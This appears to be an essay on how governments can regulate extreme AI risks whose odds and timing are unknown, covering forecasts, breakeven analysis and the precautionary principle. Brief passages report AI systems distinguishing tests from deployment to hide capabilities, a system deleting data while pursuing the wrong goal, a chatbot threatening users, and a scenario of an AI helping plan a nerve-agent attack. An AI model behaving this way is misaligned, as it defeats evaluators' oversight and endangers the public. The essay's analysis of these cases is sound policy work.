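# How policy should act on extreme technology risks whose odds and timing are unknown

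## A decision with extreme stakes, unknown odds and an unknown date

Some technologies could do harm that no later policy could undo, but nobody knows how likely that harm is or when it would come. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear power, genetic engineering and industrial chemicals, and now face a more acute version with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators usually count past accidents, estimate how many a rule would prevent and compare the savings with the cost. They have little data for that method here, because the accident they want to prevent has never happened and might happen only once.

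"Uncertain risk" covers four separate questions: how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, when it would come, and whether anyone could undo it. The answers vary independently. Seismologists can be nearly sure that a known fault will produce a large earthquake without being able to name the decade. Programmers in the 1990s knew to the second when the date in old software would roll over to 2000, but not how much would break. Severity is also separate from permanence. A recession can cost millions of people their jobs and then end, whereas publishing an AI model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) may hurt nobody that day but cannot be undone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. All four questions are open for the gravest harms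 that people fear from AI. Calling the danger "remote" may mean that it is improbable or that it is decades away, and these require different policies.

### Kinds of not knowing

The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes argued separately in 1921 that some unknowns differ in kind from the odds of a gamble. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies their distinction to regulation in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Under *risk*, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance that an activity kills a participant. Under *bounded uncertainty*, the decision-maker knows only a range of probabilities. If the chance of death is between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000, and ten million people are exposed, a regulator should expect between 250 and 500 deaths and has no basis for favoring any figure within that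 range. The width of the range matters a good deal, since a probability between 1.99% and 2% is risk for all practical purposes, while one between 1% and 99% gives almost no information.

*Knightian uncertainty* proper begins where people can name the outcomes but can assign them no probabilities. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster: a political scientist, if pressed, will produce a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would dream of acting on the number. Keynes's examples were nearer home, among them the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time. (Sunstein dates that passage to 1921; it comes from an article of 1937.)

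In a state of *ignorance*, people cannot even list the possible outcomes. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, no one had thought of damage to the ozone layer, so no one could have estimated its odds. *AI under great uncertainty* (2021) extends the idea to decisions where the options or the boundaries of the problem are unclear, and includes the use of AI in public administration among them.

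*Deep uncertainty* exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the right model, its inputs or the probabilities, even if each of them is privately confident. The dispute over when AI will match human workers is an example. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

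People disagree about where an AI catastrophe belongs on this scale. Sunstein gives three reasons why odds may be unknown: the event is new, the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can foresee, or the causes are too many to identify. All three plausibly apply to advanced AI, though Sunstein says only that some people seem to regard AI as an uncertain risk of catastrophe. Others think a good forecaster can always give at least a range of odds. Whether such a range may guide law is a separate question. The classification can also change, since research sometimes turns ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk.

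Keynes listed the habits people fall back on when they have to act despite uncertainty. They assume that the future will resemble the present, that current prices already reflect what anyone knows, and that the majority is probably right. Sunstein gives an AI example of the first habit, the argument that AI will not produce horrific harm because earlier inventions did not. Keynes thought all these habits were liable to collapse. A government that chooses no method for handling uncertainty will probably end up using one of them.

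### How far apart the dates are

Forecasts of advanced AI show how little anyone can say about when it will arrive. The most alarming recent one is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), published in June, gives much later dates from a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions. Sarma and colleagues report a third set of dates from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

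| Source | Who answered, and when | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | The group's own forecasters, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | The same | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
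| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
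| Sarma and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| Sarma and colleagues | The same | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey, yet their medians are 69 years apart, depending on whether the question concerns tasks or labour as a whole. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But they note that a change of framing can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes one such effect, in which researchers gave different forecasts when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year it would reach a given probability. Respondents whose forecasts shift this easily with framing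 do not have firm beliefs about dates.

The panel's 2050 date also needs careful reading, because it is a conditional median. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked for a year, assuming this happened. The experts' answers put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Read as one person's forecast, the two sets of answers give a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years.

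Some of the difference between the rows arises because they refer to different milestones. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then spreads into ordinary products, and then has a measurable effect on society. Transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, belongs to the last stage. In American manufacturing, productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, though software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. For extreme harm, the first stage may matter most, because a system that can help build a weapon is dangerous before many people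 use it, even if it doesn't meet any definition of general intelligence.

The disagreement remains even after the milestones are sorted, and the available evidence does not settle it. Lifland and colleagues rely most on a November report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time). They estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts had put the chance of such a pace below 4%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders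 cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies to reach the opposite conclusion. Naam finds that the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the short forecasts imply. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published comparable detail, so the two sides rely on data from different companies.

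Track records give no easy way to choose between these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR credited a model with just over three hours before the survey had closed, so the panel seems to have underestimated the pace of progress. But the AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), released in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and within a year the group was writing about 2027 as a possible date. The longer trend is towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting platform Metaculus fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Such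 shared movement is some evidence for earlier dates, though forecasters who read the same news are not independent. Serious forecasts still range from next year into the next century.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government facing that spread can make two mistakes. It can take precautions against a harm that would not have happened (a *false alarm*), or fail to act in time on a credible warning of a harm that then happens (a *missed warning*). The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that early measures may prove unnecessary, but that delay may leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible.

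With the evidence held fixed, a government that acts on weaker warnings will miss fewer real threats but respond to more false alarms. Only better evidence reduces both errors. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue from this that the first AI rules should aim at producing evidence, and they warn that a very high standard of proof leads to systematic neglect of certain risks. They point to tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence delayed regulation and protected the industries. The examples are good, but they were chosen in hindsight. We now know that those warnings were true, but at the time it could be hard to tell honest doubters from paid ones.

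A missed warning is also easier to recognize than a false alarm, because it leaves victims. When a precaution is followed by a quiet decade, nobody can easily tell whether it worked or was never needed, so officials learn slowly from false alarms and may mistake successful precautions for them. Some failures are neither missed warnings nor false alarms. A rule can address a real danger and not work, or the harm can be one that no one had thought to warn about.

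### Why the evidence comes late

If better evidence reduces both errors, it might seem sensible to wait for it. Writers on technology policy have found several obstacles.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the *pacing problem* as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. Research also falls behind. The 2023 survey behind the 2047 median did not appear in a journal until October 2025, and the first International AI Safety Report was followed by two updates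 that autumn because the technology was changing too fast for a yearly schedule.

A faster legislature would still face *Collingridge's dilemma*, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. A technology is easiest to steer when people understand it least. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, firms, customers and public services depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is already happening with AI. Bengio and colleagues describe how a few models underpin applications in health care, finance and education, so repairing one after deployment can disrupt many services at once. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, and favoured governance that adapts as evidence arrives.

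His account assumes that a technology's harms become apparent while they can still be corrected, even if correction is costly. That was true of cars and many chemicals. If the harm is extreme and irreversible, there might be no conclusive evidence of it until the catastrophe has happened.

Bengio and colleagues call the position this leaves policymakers in the *evidence dilemma*. If they act early, they may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the AI report adds reasons why waiting may not produce the evidence. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. Developers also keep much of what they know to themselves. In the case of the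 METR report, for example, the decisive data existed in November but the public could not see them.

### Lead time

Every response to a danger has a *lead time*, the time between deciding on it and having it work. Suppose a licensing scheme for powerful AI needs four years to pass the law, hire staff and develop meaningful tests. To prevent a harm that would come in 2047, the government must begin by 2043. For a harm in 2030 it must begin by 2026, and for one in 2028 it should have begun in 2024. Nobody knows the deadline because nobody knows when the harm would come. Waiting for a clear sign of danger is safe only if the sign will come at least one lead time before the harm.

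*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) concludes that the case for strong intervention in a complex system may weaken as knowledge improves, which its authors call counterintuitive. This is because a step that would have prevented the harm when information was poor may no longer work by the time information is good.

An unknown date is therefore a reason to decide now what to prepare, but it does not by itself justify starting restrictions now. Training inspectors or drafting an emergency power leaves developers free to carry on, and responses with short lead times can wait. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policy on jobs can follow changes observed in the labour market, whereas safety and security measures have to follow AI capabilities, which appear earlier. They compare the task to defence planning, where officials prepare for plausible and grave contingencies without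 first agreeing on the odds. No government can prepare for everything, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes judging each capability a government might build by whether it would be useful in many possible futures and whether it offers cheap protection in the worst.

Preparation can fail too. It costs money every year, and inspectors trained on the systems of 2026 may know the wrong things by 2040. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half. He considers a plan bad if it needs the crucial events to come later than 2027, and also bad if it has no fallback should they fail to come in 2027. Work that shortens the lead time does well on this test. If a standing team could put the licensing scheme into operation in six months instead of four years, the deadline for a harm at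 the start of 2030 would move from the beginning of 2026 to the middle of 2029.

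## Whether unreliable probabilities can justify regulation

A licensing scheme restricts what developers may do, so a government that proposes one has to explain why the danger is likely enough to warrant it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base restrictions on any of the many estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They object to the state limiting what people may build because of a number that nobody can justify, but not to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts privately.

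### The case against the numbers

To persuade a sceptic, a forecaster can point to similar past events, a theory of how the event would happen, or a record of good judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political forecasters find it harder to choose a class, since a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Proposed reference classes for AI include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.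 The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems and not the future ones that people fear.

Asteroid risk shows what an adequate theory looks like. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to end civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI risk. The best-known attempt, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, addressed when human-level AI would arrive, which is an easier question than whether it would kill everyone. The report estimated how much computing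 power such AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain, and when developers would have it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, most of the report's disputed assumptions held up, but its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants had incentives to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

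Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction. They also argue on statistical grounds that a forecaster could overstate every remote danger and still keep an excellent record. If one forecaster always states the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, their forecasts differ only on rare events, and only slightly, so their average scores are almost identical. With a floor of ε, the gap in the standard logarithmic score is of order ε², and telling the two forecasters apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, which is a hundred million for a 1% floor.

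The number of questions is that large partly because most of them concern ordinary events. A contest about rare events alone would need far fewer. If a thousand questions had true chances spread evenly between zero and 1%, about five events would happen, while the forecaster with the 1% floor would predict at least ten. The statistical objection is therefore weaker than it looks, though the events in such a contest would still be very unlike AI extinction.

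Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. One reason is that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The other is the logarithmic score, which is used to grade forecasts. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who has only a rough range is better off reporting the upper end.

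Their remaining premise is that the state in a liberal democracy must be able to justify a restriction to the people it binds, and that a contested belief those people could reasonably reject is not sufficient justification. Their example is limits on openly released models, which would place a definite burden on users for a speculative benefit.

The essay's conclusion goes further than its premises. It claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, but a reader asked in a comment how anyone could know this if nobody can estimate the danger. The essay answers a similar worry by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. But people who have to live with a technology may also reasonably reject the belief that it is safe.

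### Pandemics and climate as precedents

The law professor Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments have long regulated dangers they could not quantify, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. Tokson thinks much existing law would be invalid if governments could not act on beliefs that reasonable people reject. Tokson favours precaution aimed at the worst case, and cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave lower estimates, with half at 3% or below and three-quarters at 12% or below.

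Tokson also thinks forecasters can estimate the chance of extinction by splitting it into component probabilities and multiplying them. To judge whether anyone will build superhuman AI, they can look at existing systems that outperform people at particular tasks. To judge whether it would be safe, they can look at systems that have pursued the wrong goal, such as one trained to sort data quickly that deleted the data. To judge what would follow, they can look at what has happened to other species since humans came to dominate the planet, as extinctions now run at 100 to 1,000 times their historical rate.

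Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it does not remove the uncertainty. If an analyst can place each of three steps only between 1% and 50%, the product lies anywhere between one in a million and one in eight. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and warned that averages mislead when the inputs range over several orders of magnitude. Breaking the problem into steps does at least show where two people disagree.

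The precedents only partly support Tokson. At least five respiratory pandemics have struck since 1918, so planners have a reference class for the next natural one, even if they cannot say how bad it will be. They have no reference class for an engineered pandemic, but governments still restrict work with smallpox, and few people think they should wait until they know how often such pandemics occur. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that only well-founded probabilities can justify restrictions. But no one disputes that smallpox kills or how it spreads, whereas experts dispute how AI could cause human extinction as well as how likely it is.

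Climate scientists had a physical theory before they could measure much damage. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who say that early researchers on global warming and the ozone layer predicted harm before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction led others to look. Climate policy is therefore a good precedent for acting before harm appears, but it gives little support for acting without a theory. Tokson concedes that AI is currently more uncertain than climate change. But Tokson misses the sceptics' point in complaining that they want danger quantified "to the last decimal place", because the estimates they reject differ by a factor of a hundred.

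### How AI forecasts have fared

Since that exchange, it has become possible to check many forecasts about AI capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

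Other reviews of forecasts found smaller errors over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts for that year were mostly close, and almost exact on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%), but 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills. By contrast, in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2030, and a model reached it soon after the survey closed. Forecasters are also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges they were 90% sure of, and the ranges for one question were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the correct answer.

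Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this sort because AI milestones are not unique or rare events, but they warn that milestones are often ambiguous and that test scores are weak evidence of real-world effects. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that stating probabilities lets others see who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also advised anyone who used the extinction estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters' lower figures, since trained forecasters usually beat specialists. But specialists have done better at forecasting AI capabilities, which casts some doubt on that advice. Superforecasters whose low estimates of extinction depended on slow progress now have a reason to raise them.

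The record provides much less evidence about the rest of the chain. Most forecasters, Todd among them, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, observes that people who predicted rapid improvement have been correct, but the social transformation that many of them also predicted has not yet come. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI, made this kind of error in 2016 when he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. AI now reads many scans, but cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and radiologists do other work too. Hinton's error is a reason to distrust confident claims about AI's consequences, including claims that they will be mild, though Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026)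 treats it as a reason not to legislate on predictions like his. A system's score on a mathematics test cannot show whether its developers will keep control of it.

### Working backwards from the cost

A regulator may be able to decide without settling on a probability. In *breakeven analysis*, the regulator calculates how large or how likely a harm must be for a precaution to justify its cost, then asks whether the actual size or likelihood plausibly exceeds that threshold. Sunstein gives the example of a rule, perhaps on cybersecurity, that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, with no probabilities for any point in the range. The rule should go ahead because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to ban a technology that does $500 million of harm and brings between $600 million and $500 billion of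 benefit.

Precautions against extreme harm are seldom easy to justify, because they bring no benefit if the harm was never going to happen. The regulator needs to know the *breakeven probability*, the lowest probability of harm at which the precaution is worth its cost. If a rule costs C a year and reduces the chance of a loss L by a fraction r, the breakeven probability is C / (r × L).

A rule that costs $10 billion a year and halves the chance of a $10 trillion loss would save an expected $5 trillion × p each year, where p is the yearly chance of the loss without the rule. The rule breaks even when p is 0.2%, which adds up to about 2% over a decade. Officials who disagree over whether the chance is 1% or 5% a year can still agree on the rule, because both figures are above 0.2%. The table gives the breakeven probability for other assumptions, with the cost still at $10 billion a year.

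| Share of the chance that the rule removes | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% a year | 0.2% a year | 0.02% a year |
| 10% | 10% a year | 1% a year | 0.1% a year |
| 1% | 100% a year | 10% a year | 1% a year |

Breakeven analysis stops helping when credible estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the breakeven probability. Suppose the rule halved the chance of extinction and a government valued that loss at only $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The breakeven probability would then be 0.02% a year. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament comes to about 0.005% a year and the median AI expert's to about 0.04%, so the rule fails on the superforecaster's estimate and passes on the expert's. It would pass on both if the government placed a much higher value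 on human survival, but the result would then depend on that valuation.

The assumption that the rule halves the chance is also as hard to support as the probability itself. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the danger, then r, the fraction by which the rule reduces the chance, is negative and no probability justifies the rule. Another reader of their essay pointed out that AI has no clear baseline for measuring r. Climate modellers can describe a world in which nobody cuts emissions for the climate's sake, but AI companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions.

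In Sunstein's hardest case, a technology might cause anything from no harm to $900 billion of harm, or even extinction, and its benefits might range from nothing to $2 trillion. If nobody can assign probabilities to these outcomes, regulators can't compare the technology's expected harms with its expected benefits.

One old proposal for such cases, the *principle of insufficient reason*, is that people who know nothing about the probabilities should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary, since not knowing the probabilities is no evidence that they are equal. The resulting probabilities also depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" get 50% each, but splitting the first into "catastrophe by accident" and "catastrophe by misuse" raises the total chance of catastrophe to two-thirds.

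A range of probabilities has the same defect. Suppose the yearly chance of the $10 trillion loss is between 0.0001% and 1%. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is about 0.5%, and the $10 billion rule passes easily. But it is just as natural to interpret "we have no idea" as meaning that every factor of ten is equally likely. The average is then about 0.11%, and the rule fails.

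### Writing the catastrophe and pricing it separately

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case of ignorance, because nobody can list all the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Drug regulators, by contrast, know what liver damage looks like before they test a drug for it, and climate scientists know which quantities to measure.

One proposal for estimating AI risk is modelled on American terrorism insurance. Officials send insurers a detailed scenario of an attack that has never happened. In one, a car bomb carrying 15,000 curies of caesium-137 explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with the wind from the south-west. The insurers estimate what they would have to pay. Under the proposal, an agency would write a similar scenario about AI, and a separate community of underwriters would estimate its likelihood and cost. The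 agency would combine their estimates with data on real events, publish the scenario and the figures, then write another.

The expected yearly loss from a catastrophe is its frequency multiplied by its severity. If an analyst has a probability π of thinking of the catastrophe unaided, they will on average leave out a share 1 − π of that loss. For example, a $1 trillion disaster expected once in a thousand years has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it will understate that loss by an average of $800 million a year. Even with help, analysts will leave out disasters that nobody has imagined.

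A procedure for inventing disasters could inflate fears. To prevent this, Carpenter and colleagues rely on having writers invent the stories and separate underwriters estimate the risk. The underwriters can put the risk at almost zero, however vivid the story is. In the model, this corrects an alarming story if the underwriters become more accurate as the imagined disaster gets bigger. If they are as frightened as the writers, their estimate may push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay the technology. An analyst who had never thought of the scenario would then do better. Such false alarms are most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one.

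Much therefore depends on the underwriters' estimates, and there is little reason to expect them to be accurate about AI. The model assumes that their errors about losses average out to zero, though the paper acknowledges that estimates of an imagined catastrophe cannot be checked against reality. The Atlanta exercise is a precedent mainly for estimating losses, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is about likelihood, and no insurer has claims data on a loss of control over AI.

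The stories may be more useful than the prices. In one, a terrorist asks an AI model for lethal compounds that are cheap to make, then spreads a nerve agent through the New York subway. Readers can see where to intervene, for instance by having security agencies check laboratory supplies when a model receives such a request. That helps planners whatever the probability is. Publishing the stories is also dangerous, because attackers can read them and a misaligned AI system might favour harms that nobody had written about. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the stories private. They also warn that a horrifying story does not by itself justify the strictest response.

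### How much proof to demand

Politicians have rejected AI rules for lack of evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to impose safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is a biased sample. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court might later read the records. A clean record can also mislead, as when nine successful flights of the space shuttle *Challenger* led engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth.

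Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules quickly. They list 15 aims, including a register of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

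*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, asked that risks meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found its milestones too vague to act on and criticized it for not disclosing five authors' ties to industry. Those ties are worth knowing about, but they do not refute the argument. Bommasani and a larger group argued in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it. The two camps now largely agree on that point. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is also compatible with it, since they favour measures that would help even if the danger were negligible.

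Better reporting may not settle the disagreement over costly restrictions. Incident reports can reveal dangerous capabilities and near misses, but they cannot provide a frequency for an event that would happen only once. A government that requires such a frequency before restricting a technology will therefore never restrict one because of this kind of risk.

Breakeven analysis suggests that the standard for justifying a rule should vary with its cost. A reporting duty that cost $20 million a year and removed only 1% of the chance of a $10 trillion loss would break even if the annual chance of that loss were 0.02%, a tenth of the figure for the $10 billion rule. Casper and colleagues go too far in calling the downside of registration practically negligible, because they do not estimate it. The 1% is also uncertain, because a register reduces risk only if officials can understand what developers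 report and have the power to act on it.

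## The precautionary principle and worst-case reasoning

Newsom's call for empirical evidence before regulating AI raises the question of what a government may do about a serious danger before scientists have established it. Environmental lawyers have argued over this since the 1980s, and many of them answer with the *precautionary principle*, which has several versions. Under the weak versions, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. The strong versions prohibit the risky activity.

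Every version of the precautionary principle specifies a kind of harm, a level of knowledge about it and a remedy, and changing any of these makes the principle stricter or looser. For example, requiring incident reports for technologies with a known way of killing millions would disrupt very little, while banning every activity that nobody could prove harmless would stop almost everything.

### What each version would require of a frontier developer

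The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rules out one excuse for inaction but does not specify which measures to take.

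Applied to AI by analogy, the Rio wording would not directly require anything of a frontier developer. A legislature could not reject a reporting duty merely because nobody had proved that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it could still reject the duty as ineffective or too expensive. Officials would also need a way to judge whether a measure was cost-effective, which is difficult when the odds of a catastrophe are unknown.

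The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes a procedure for applying the principle. Officials begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. They may invoke the principle only if someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and the evaluation cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. They then compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. This comparison is not only economic, because protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. Officials choose a measure in proportion to the level of protection they want and review it as the science develops. A total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but they may also decide only to fund research.

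European institutions applied this reasoning to "mad cow disease" when scientists did not yet understand its danger well. They banned exports of British beef to stop the disease from spreading, and in 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld the ban. The court held that the institutions could act before the reality and seriousness of the danger were fully apparent.

A frontier developer under this procedure could face anything from a voluntary recommendation to a prohibition. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, is more specific. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Developers who sign the code accept that precaution matters most where the data do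 not yet permit a complete assessment. They therefore agree to consider both what existing models can do and where research and adoption are heading when they identify dangers.

For each serious risk, a signatory normally defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It adds a safety margin because tests may miss some of what a model can do and users may get around its safeguards. The signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing for that margin. Otherwise it must first reduce the risk and, if necessary, withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. It also gives the EU's AI Office a written justification, which must describe the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

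Under the code, developers have to produce the evidence, but they also propose the standard for judging it. Two companies with similar models could set different standards, and the AI Office would have to decide whether each company's explanation for its standard was good enough.

A full reversal of the burden of proof would go further. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a version of it in 1982, ten years before the milder Rio wording. Its World Charter for Nature says that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Countries that require prior approval for particular products apply a similar idea. According to the European Commission, they treat those products as dangerous until businesses have done the scientific work to show they are safe. Europe does this for medicines, pesticides and food additives. According to EUR-Lex's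 *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, regulators may also require producers of other products to prove there is no danger, but only case by case.

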